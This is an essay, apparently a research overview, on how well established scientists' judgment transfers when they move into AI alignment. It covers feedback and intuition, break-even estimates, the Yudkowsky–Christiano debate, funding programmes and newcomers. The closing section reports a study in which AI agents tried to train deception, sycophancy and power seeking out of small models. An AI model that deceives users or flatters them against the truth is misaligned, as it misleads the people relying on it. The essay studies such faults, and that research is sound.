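Scientists often can't explain why a problem seems promising, so they have to decide how far to trust the feeling. Daniel Kahneman studied errors in judgment, while Gary Klein studied experienced people who make good decisions at work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that the quality of an intuition depends on two conditions. The environment must be predictable enough to contain regular patterns, and the person must have had an opportunity to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that good expert judgment exists, but only under conditions that researchers can specify.

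Learning a pattern generally requires clear and reasonably prompt feedback. Scientists get very different amounts of feedback on the four parts of taste. A badly designed experiment produces results that are hard to interpret, and colleagues or reviewers soon complain. A scientist who runs one experiment a month sees 240 results in 20 years.

Feedback on importance comes much more slowly. Suppose a scientist works on one main problem at a time, spends three years on each, and has to wait another five to see whether the work mattered. She learns the outcome of her first choice in year 8 and of her fifth in year 20. Five outcomes are not much to learn from, especially when luck affects all of them. She can also learn from colleagues' projects, but she never sees what would have come of the problems that everyone turned down.

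Feedback on whether to stop a project is even worse. If she abandons it, she usually never learns whether another six months would have saved it. If she continues and succeeds, she can't be sure it was the best use of her time.

So scientists have had the most chance to develop reliable intuition about how to design tests, and the least about which problems matter and when to stop working on one. A famous scientist's confidence about which problems matter may rest on a handful of successes, which is a reason to be cautious about her intuition even in her own field.

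An intuition that is well founded at home can also mislead in a new field, because the patterns may be different. Suppose a chemist has learned to continue with a project if the first results look clean. Clean first results appear in 80% of the projects that eventually work and in 20% of those that don't, and this is true in both his old field and his new one. The fields differ only in how many ideas work in the first place:

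| | Old field | New field |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that eventually work | 50% | 10% |
| Ideas that work and start with clean results | 40% | 8% |
| Ideas that fail but start with clean results | 10% | 18% |
| Chance of success after clean results | 80% | 31% |

Continuing after a clean start was the right decision four times out of five in the chemist's old field, but it is right less than one time in three in his new one. These numbers are invented, but fields do differ in how often ideas work, and the chemist has no reason to notice the change until several projects have failed. He could avoid this mistake by asking specialists how often a promising start leads to a successful project.

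The case is harder if the sign itself stops working, perhaps because measurements in the new field are much noisier and clean first results are mostly luck. The chemist would then have to learn new signs, and how fast he learned them would depend on how soon he could find out whether he was right.

### Following scientists through a change of field

No study seems to have tracked how the same scientists choose problems before and after they change fields. The experiments compare different people on the same task, and the reviewer studies compare reviewers whose expertise is closer to or further from a proposal's topic. Both could miss how a person's judgment develops over the first few years in a new field, which is what matters most to someone who moves permanently.

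Large citation studies contain one weak hint that research taste may not fully carry over between fields. If taste improved with experience and carried over fully, experienced researchers should keep some of their advantage after a complete change of literature. They keep none in the career-age regression by Hill and colleagues, but that pattern doesn't hold up when each researcher's papers are compared with one another, and hit rates depend on much besides taste.

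A proper study would ask scientists who were about to change fields to list the projects they were considering and rate each one's importance and chance of success. They would do this once for their old field and again each year in the new one, and record which projects they abandoned and why. Specialists would rate the same projects without knowing who proposed them, and researchers would check the outcomes several years later. For comparison, specialists who stayed in the target field and beginners who had just entered it would make the same lists. The study would take perhaps ten years, which may be why nobody seems to have done it.

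For now, the evidence on each part of taste comes from different tasks and different people:

| Part of taste | Closest evidence | Does it carry over? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging importance | Medical reviewers scored distant proposals more generously, and NIH committees recognised good work better when a permanent member knew the area | Probably only in part, even between nearby areas | Moderate for nearby areas, none for distant ones |
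| Predicting what will work | Professors from other areas of psychology planned logical tasting studies that were unlikely to work | Poorly at first, though advice from specialists may help | Weak: one small experiment |
| Predicting published results | The neuroscientists most expert on a topic did only slightly better than the rest | Unknown outside neuroscience | Moderate within the field, none across fields |
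| Designing an informative test | Psychologists from other areas shared the memory specialists' general skills but not their specialised ones | Largely, between fields that use similar methods | Moderate: large differences from students, but only ten professors |
| Knowing when to stop | None that tests it directly | Unknown, with poor feedback even in the home field | None |

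## What should an established scientist entering AI alignment expect?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. A scientist who moves into it from a distant field should probably expect a year or two of weaker work, as after any large change of field. The harm to their career may be smaller than usual, because funders are spending heavily and some employers care little about citations. The greater danger is that their work will look successful but do nothing to make AI safer, and that they will never find out.

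The predictions in this section are inferences, because no study seems to have measured what happens to scientists' impact when they enter alignment. The nearest bibliometric studies cover other subjects. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps 6,442 papers from twelve computing conferences and the links between them. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) tracks researchers who move into AI from other parts of computer science, but doesn't separate alignment from the rest of AI. A prediction therefore has to start from the general pivot penalty and adjust for how alignment differs from other fields.

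### How much a newcomer has to learn

Alignment has a short history. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found that research increased significantly only from 2015, and they considered most of the technical problems still open. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) also shows publications growing since 2016. This should lower the penalty, because newcomers have less to catch up on than in most sciences.

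Researchers already in the field haven't had long to get ahead either. For an experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) recruited 28 experienced researchers, who averaged only 2.5 years in AI safety.

Alignment is a young field, but COVID-19 was an even newer subject, and researchers from distant fields still did worse on it. Most current alignment research is also about machine learning systems, and machine learning has a long history. A machine learning researcher who takes up alignment may hardly be pivoting, whereas a cell biologist has to learn the literature of both fields.

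The field also changes quickly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorts AI safety papers by subject and compares their shares over five years:

| Subject | Share of safety papers in 2020 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how models work (interpretability) | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling | 18% | 60% |
| Agent foundations (the most theoretical work) | 17.6% | 0.6% |

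Rapid change in AI alignment, as in other fields, erodes insiders' lead but also makes older papers a poor guide for newcomers. These two effects may roughly cancel out for a newcomer who works full time with active researchers, but the pace of change probably raises the pivot penalty for a professor who reads in the evenings while still running their old laboratory.

Mathematicians and theoretical physicists might find agent foundations the most inviting part of alignment because it most resembles their current work. The table suggests they would have few colleagues there, though it exaggerates the decline. The share fell by a factor of about 29, so if the total number of safety papers grew 29-fold, theorists would be writing as many papers as before. Shares from years with few papers are also unstable, and some theorists publish outside the conferences and journals that such counts cover.

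A newcomer's first contacts may matter more than usual because the wider field consists of two groups that rarely mix. *Mind the Gap!* distinguishes safety research, which focuses on highly capable and possibly deceptive systems, from ethics research, which focuses on present harms such as social bias. It measures the tendency of papers to link with others on their own side at 83.1%, and finds that collaboration between the sides depends on a handful of people. A scientist who enters through one group could easily mistake its view of the important problems for the whole field's.

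### Money, jobs and credit

Demand for alignment researchers has grown very fast. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reports that in 2026 the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $160 million to a single new organisation, Resolution, which had nearly 30 staff within its first couple of months. The two sums aren't strictly comparable, because the larger grant may cover several years.

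Money on this scale can give a newcomer computing power, colleagues and time to learn. Like other kinds of support, it probably improves the work overall more than it reduces the penalty for changing fields, but for a scientist who is short of money in their home field, that improvement could still outweigh the penalty. A field short of people may also hire newcomers whom a crowded field would turn away, which would lower newcomers' average results without making the move harder for any one of them.

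Alignment researchers often publish in preprints, conference papers and online posts, and they read and build on work that has never appeared in a journal. Failing to publish in a journal therefore matters less, which reduces one part of the pivot penalty. But work that skips peer review misses a check for errors, and newcomers are likely to make more of them.

These habits also make citations a poor guide to how newcomers are doing. Citation databases cover online posts badly, and conference proceedings distort the usual measure of pivot size. A chemist who moved into alignment and wrote only widely read forum posts might appear in the data to have stopped doing research.

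Some employers and funders use standards other than citation counts. Resolution's advertisement for an operational co-founder lists sustaining "a culture of celebrating negative research results" among the job's concerns. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed applications to its main alignment fund for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability. A newcomer whose first three projects fail for good reasons should suffer less under such standards than in a university department that counts citations. These standards don't make the work itself better, though, and anyone who later wants to return to their old field will have to explain the gap to people who count citations.

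### Weak feedback

An alignment researcher can find out within hours whether a new training method makes a model lie less often on a test, but nobody can yet check directly whether the method would keep a far more capable system under human control.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes important "fuzzy" tasks whose results are hard to check, so a programme of such research could look compelling and still contain critical errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The paper is about handing research over to AI, but the same worry applies to human newcomers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports early evidence, from a small sample of papers, that independent verification is largely absent from the field, which suggests that researchers do little to catch one another's errors.

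Weak feedback in alignment probably makes the pivot penalty smaller as measured by citations, but larger in ways citations don't capture. A newcomer to chemistry who misunderstands the field finds that reactions fail, but a newcomer to alignment who makes the same mistake might produce an elegant result that colleagues praise and cite, and still not discover the misunderstanding. Good intuition requires regular patterns and a chance to learn them, and researchers have hardly any chance to learn how their work affects catastrophic risk.

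Alignment specialists also work with weak feedback. If nobody gets reliable feedback on which results matter, specialists can't have learned much from it, and their lead over newcomers in judging which results matter should be small. Weak feedback may therefore lower the quality of everyone's work more than it increases the penalty for changing fields.

### A break-even estimate

Suppose that 10% of a scientist's papers are hits, and that entering alignment cuts this by 40%, the published figure for an average change of broad field. The hit rate falls to 6%. If *d* is the share of hits lost, the move breaks even when a success in alignment is worth this many times as much as one in the old field:

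**break-even value = 1 / (1 − d)**

With a loss of 40%, this is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

What a particular scientist should expect depends heavily on how one applies the general figures to them. The 40% is a drop of 2 percentage points from an average hit rate of 5%. A scientist who starts at 10% might also lose 2 points, which would be only a fifth of their hits. But someone who has always drawn on one literature and now draws on an entirely different one should lose more than the average mover.

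| Assumed loss | Hit rate after the move | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Average change of field, as a loss of 2 points | 8% | 1.25 |
| Average change of field, as a loss of 40% | 6% | 1.7 |
| Entirely new literature, as a loss of 5 points | 5% | 2 |
| Entirely new literature, as a loss of 70% | 3% | 3.3 |

The 5 points in the third row are close to the gap between papers the same person published in the same year. The last row uses the raw gap between the smallest and largest pivots, so it includes differences between people and is probably too pessimistic.

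The table also treats the loss as permanent. In the earlier example of a researcher who moves completely to another field, the expected loss was 5 points in the first year, 2.8 in the second, 0.6 in the third and nothing after that. If the loss fades in this way, the break-even value depends on how many years of useful work remain:

| Years of work remaining | Publishes from the start | Spends the first year only learning |
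|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The right-hand column assumes that a year of study doesn't reduce the later losses at all, which is surely too pessimistic. Even so, a scientist with ten years ahead can spare a year to study, but one with two years probably can't.

Even younger scientists entering alignment might need to think in terms of two years, which in most fields only those near retirement would need to do. Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI has predicted AI could be capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months. Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives a range from several months to several years. If automation leaves little for human researchers to do, the years after it don't count in the calculation. Automation would then also shorten the useful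 career of a scientist who stayed in their old field, but perhaps by less, if experiments there depend on equipment and living material.

The calculation leaves out a good deal:

- It ignores what would have happened otherwise. If ten other people would soon have found the same alignment result, the scientist's contribution is small, and the same applies to the work they gave up.
- It leaves out the time that specialists spend teaching a newcomer, which in a field with few experienced people could be the largest cost.
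- It gives no weight to useful work that never becomes a hit, such as checking other people's results.
- It assumes that no success does harm. A persuasive but mistaken safety result could lead a company to release a system it should have held back.

It also assumes that a successful alignment paper makes AI safer. Suppose only a share *q* of them do. With 40% fewer hits, the move breaks even when a useful success is worth 1 / (0.6 × *q*) times as much as a success in the old field. Someone who thinks a useful alignment success is worth ten times as much should still move if more than about 17% of their successes would be useful.

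Many people who consider moving into alignment believe it matters far more than their own field. For them, a break-even value of 1.7 or even 3.3 is easy to meet, so the pivot penalty alone won't change their minds. Their decision depends much more on *q*, and therefore on whether they can tell useful alignment work from work that only looks useful.

### Would an eminent outsider recognise good work?

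Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment for longer than almost anyone. He thinks most eminent outsiders couldn't do good alignment research. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he writes that "you cannot just pay $5 million apiece to a bunch of legible geniuses" and expect great alignment work from them. By "legible geniuses" he means people whose brilliance is easy to see because their fields quickly show which results are good.

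He gives three reasons. Such people may not do equally great work without quick feedback. They also chose fields where others would recognise their talent, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. And the abilities that alignment requires are rare, so a given genius probably lacks them. He expects these newcomers not to know where the real difficulties are and to be unable to judge other people's work, and he thinks funders can't judge it either.

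Yudkowsky does accept that very talented people who are interested and have done the reading are more likely than a random person to make important contributions, especially if they are still in their twenties. He also imagines a better world in which half the people going into string theory had gone into alignment instead and made real progress. So he isn't dismissing outside talent as such, though people going into string theory are starting their careers, not established scientists. He would have a little more hope in a system that separated large rewards for people who have already produced good work from advance funding for people who might produce it later.

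Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. His reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), never takes up the argument about eminent outsiders directly, but several of his objections bear on it:

- **Experiments can teach.** Researchers can study small-scale versions of alignment failures and learn from trial and error, even if they must get the most dangerous system right the first time.
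- **MIRI's failures prove little.** Society has put very little effort into alignment, and MIRI would probably make no significant progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve.
- **Yudkowsky has no special authority on how research works.** Christiano doesn't think his claims rest on the history of science or on research experience.
- **Other people can see the difficulties.** Yudkowsky treats the fact that nobody else wrote his list as a sign that nobody else could have. Christiano replies that a report from his own organisation describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity.

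Christiano concedes that many alignment projects don't address the key difficulties, partly because researchers drift towards the most tractable problems. He agrees that companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so events may not force anyone to correct a mistake in time. He also points out that people in many fields choose problems that are just out of reach, whereas alignment researchers chose theirs for its importance, with no guarantee that anyone can solve it.

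That last concession should worry an established scientist the most. Part of good taste in an ordinary field is choosing problems that are hard enough to be interesting and easy enough to finish. In alignment, that habit could lead a very able person to a neat problem that doesn't matter.

The two men disagree mainly about how much we can learn about more dangerous systems from experiments on today's. If Christiano is right that we can learn a lot, alignment resembles other experimental sciences, and skill at designing experiments should carry over to it about as well as it does between neighbouring fields. If we can learn only a little, past success in a field with quick feedback is a poor guide to how someone will do in alignment.

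Yudkowsky's argument fits the evidence on intuition, which suggests that confidence formed where feedback is good can mislead where feedback is poor. His claim about rare abilities is much harder to test, since he admits he can't explain these abilities or train them in others. He writes that the existing field has no way to recognise real progress. If that's true, outsiders have no special disadvantage, and his argument is as much a reason to distrust insiders as outsiders.

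In most fields, a newcomer can rely on specialists to judge what good work looks like, but alignment specialists disagree about this. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* treats Christiano and Yudkowsky as representatives of opposing camps. A newcomer who asks only one camp for advice will get a confident answer that the other would reject, so it makes sense to have both criticise a plan before spending a year on it.

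### The Alignment Project

AISI has made the opposite bet to Yudkowsky's. Its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, pays researchers from many disciplines to work on alignment. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants in February 2026. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or at most 7.5%. The projects draw on fields such as mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

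Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The total was £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If the full £27 million went to the first 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000. Not every recipient is an outsider. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning.

The programme's design partly answers Yudkowsky's objections. Shortlisted applicants worked with AISI's team on how their research would make a difference, and expert reviewers then assessed the full proposals. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, recipients can also consult a researcher who knows the field throughout their project. A newcomer with such an adviser doesn't have to recognise good alignment work alone, but this helps only if the adviser and the reviewers can recognise it, and Yudkowsky denies that they can.

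It's too early to say who is right, because most of the projects have run for less than a year. When the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the grants, a second round was due to open, but AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It still expects to offer other academic grants.

The first round could still produce unusually good evidence about outsiders. The 41 shortlisted applicants who were not funded are a natural comparison group, since AISI thought their ideas were good enough to develop. In a few years, specialists from both camps could judge work by funded and unfunded applicants without knowing who had received a grant. They could also compare recipients from other fields with those who already worked on AI.

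### Scientists who have moved recently

The most prominent recent newcomer is Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. In July 2026, aged 38, he won the Fields Medal, the highest award in mathematics, and announced that he would work on AI safety at OpenAI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* quotes a machine learning professor, Luca Ambrogioni, who compared the appointment to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". The joke is similar to Yudkowsky's argument that a brilliant record in one activity may be weak evidence of ability in another.

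In September Tsimerman announced a new non-profit, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), with himself as scientific director. His co-founder, Andrew Critch of the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, already knows the field. The first $10 million came from Coefficient Giving, according to Allyn Jackson's interview with Tsimerman, *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*.

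Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that Tsimerman had followed AI with growing concern for a decade before the move, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on ways AI could kill all or almost all of humanity. He thinks mathematicians suit the field because they are comfortable working on problems before anyone has the right ideas.

He has also crossed between fields before, though within mathematics. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) describes how he used a concept from mathematical logic to make progress on open questions in algebraic geometry, which is some evidence that he can spot where a method from another field will help. But a proof is either right or wrong, and other mathematicians could check his. In AI safety, he wants strict procedures that prevent a model from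 taking certain actions until other conditions hold, and he admits that this is much easier to say than to do.

MAISI's plans address several of the problems that newcomers face. It will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI engineers and researchers, according to The Logic. Tsimerman wants to teach them existing theories quickly, and the institute will skip peer review when speed matters. The first research semester begins in January 2027, so there are no results yet. A semester is enough time to learn the main ideas and meet useful people, but the pivot penalty would normally take two or three years to fade. Alignment may remain a side project for participants who then return to their universities.

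Some other newcomers are applying a method from their own field to a problem that alignment researchers already recognise. Two economists with Alignment Project grants, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, study how rules, incentives and information shape behaviour. With colleagues, they are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what happens if designers deliberately make it forget things. Eva Silverstein, a physicist at Stanford, is working with her colleague Surya Ganguli on a training method that she helped develop. With current methods, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on. Hers follows a known probability distribution, which might make the outcome easier to predict and steer.

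These economists and physicists are using familiar tools to ask new questions, so their papers may be smaller pivots than the change of subject suggests. But they risk choosing alignment problems that suit their tools, whether or not those problems matter.

The founders of RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, which is led by cryptographers and other researchers, want to apply a method from their fields to AI safety. They say that researchers in cryptography and other fields have turned vague concepts into precise definitions, and then into mechanisms with guarantees that people can analyse. Cryptography is a promising source for this work because its researchers routinely assume an intelligent opponent. The plan depends on whether "safe" behaviour by an AI system can be precisely defined. RESI's founders allow for the possibility that it can't, since they count proofs that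 something is impossible as progress.

These cases are too recent to show whether eminent outsiders succeed in alignment, and we know about them because the people involved were already distinguished or had won funding. Newspapers would not have covered a mathematician who spent 2023 reading about alignment, achieved nothing and went back to number theory.

Less famous scientists may also find it harder to enter the field. In late 2025, Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson organised *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, a six-week programme at the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute. They had observed that many mathematicians want to contribute but lack a clear way to start. The Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* in Toronto also offers a two-year postdoctoral fellowship on mathematics for AI safety with Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS). Two years is closer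 to the time newcomers seem to need, but a postdoctoral post suits someone early in their career better than a professor with a laboratory.

Training programmes would provide better evidence than individual stories because they have records of everyone who started. The most useful figures from MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, or from Principles of Intelligence would show outcomes by previous field and include people who left. These figures would still reflect selection, as the records of admitted doctoral students did.

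### When AI runs the experiments

AI systems can already do some alignment research, which changes what a newcomer needs to be good at. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, two of whom work with the AI company Anthropic, tested this with agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Each team of five agents tried to correct one fault, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), in a small AI model. For up to 48 hours, the agents proposed training methods, trained the model with each one for about half an hour, and checked its scores on three to five tests. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

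The 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method for the same tests, and covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. A team of agents cost roughly $130 for that time, at about $4 an hour for each agent, not counting the cost of training the models. A researcher who used the full eight hours cost $1,200.

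The comparison wasn't fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed. The scoring also put one-shot ideas at a disadvantage, because a method had to improve the result on every test to score above zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact.

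Another comparison by Chen and colleagues is more informative about research taste, the ability to predict which approach will work. They started 30 new runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. Such predictions are valuable when each attempt takes a year, but much less so when agents can try 150 approaches in two days. A newcomer's weakness at prediction and a specialist's strength should therefore both matter less, at least for faults that a test can measure.

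Choosing what to measure may become more important. When the agents trained against only one test, their methods didn't generalise, so success depended on someone picking a good set of tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, let the agents search for promising methods, and then refine what they find. They also warn that agents have no target when a fault is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test for it, and that their findings may not apply to research that is hard to supervise.

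Outsiders might also help by widening the range of methods tried. The agents tended to settle on whatever approach dominated the literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique. But unusual methods aren't always better. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. In a broader check of the model's behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

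This division of labour could favour established experimental scientists. Designing an informative test is the part of research taste that seems to carry over best, and a psychologist who has spent twenty years measuring things that people try to hide has relevant practice. Spending two years learning to train models is riskier, since agents already do some of that work for a few dollars an hour. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues didn't compare tests designed by newcomers with those designed by alignment specialists or the agents.
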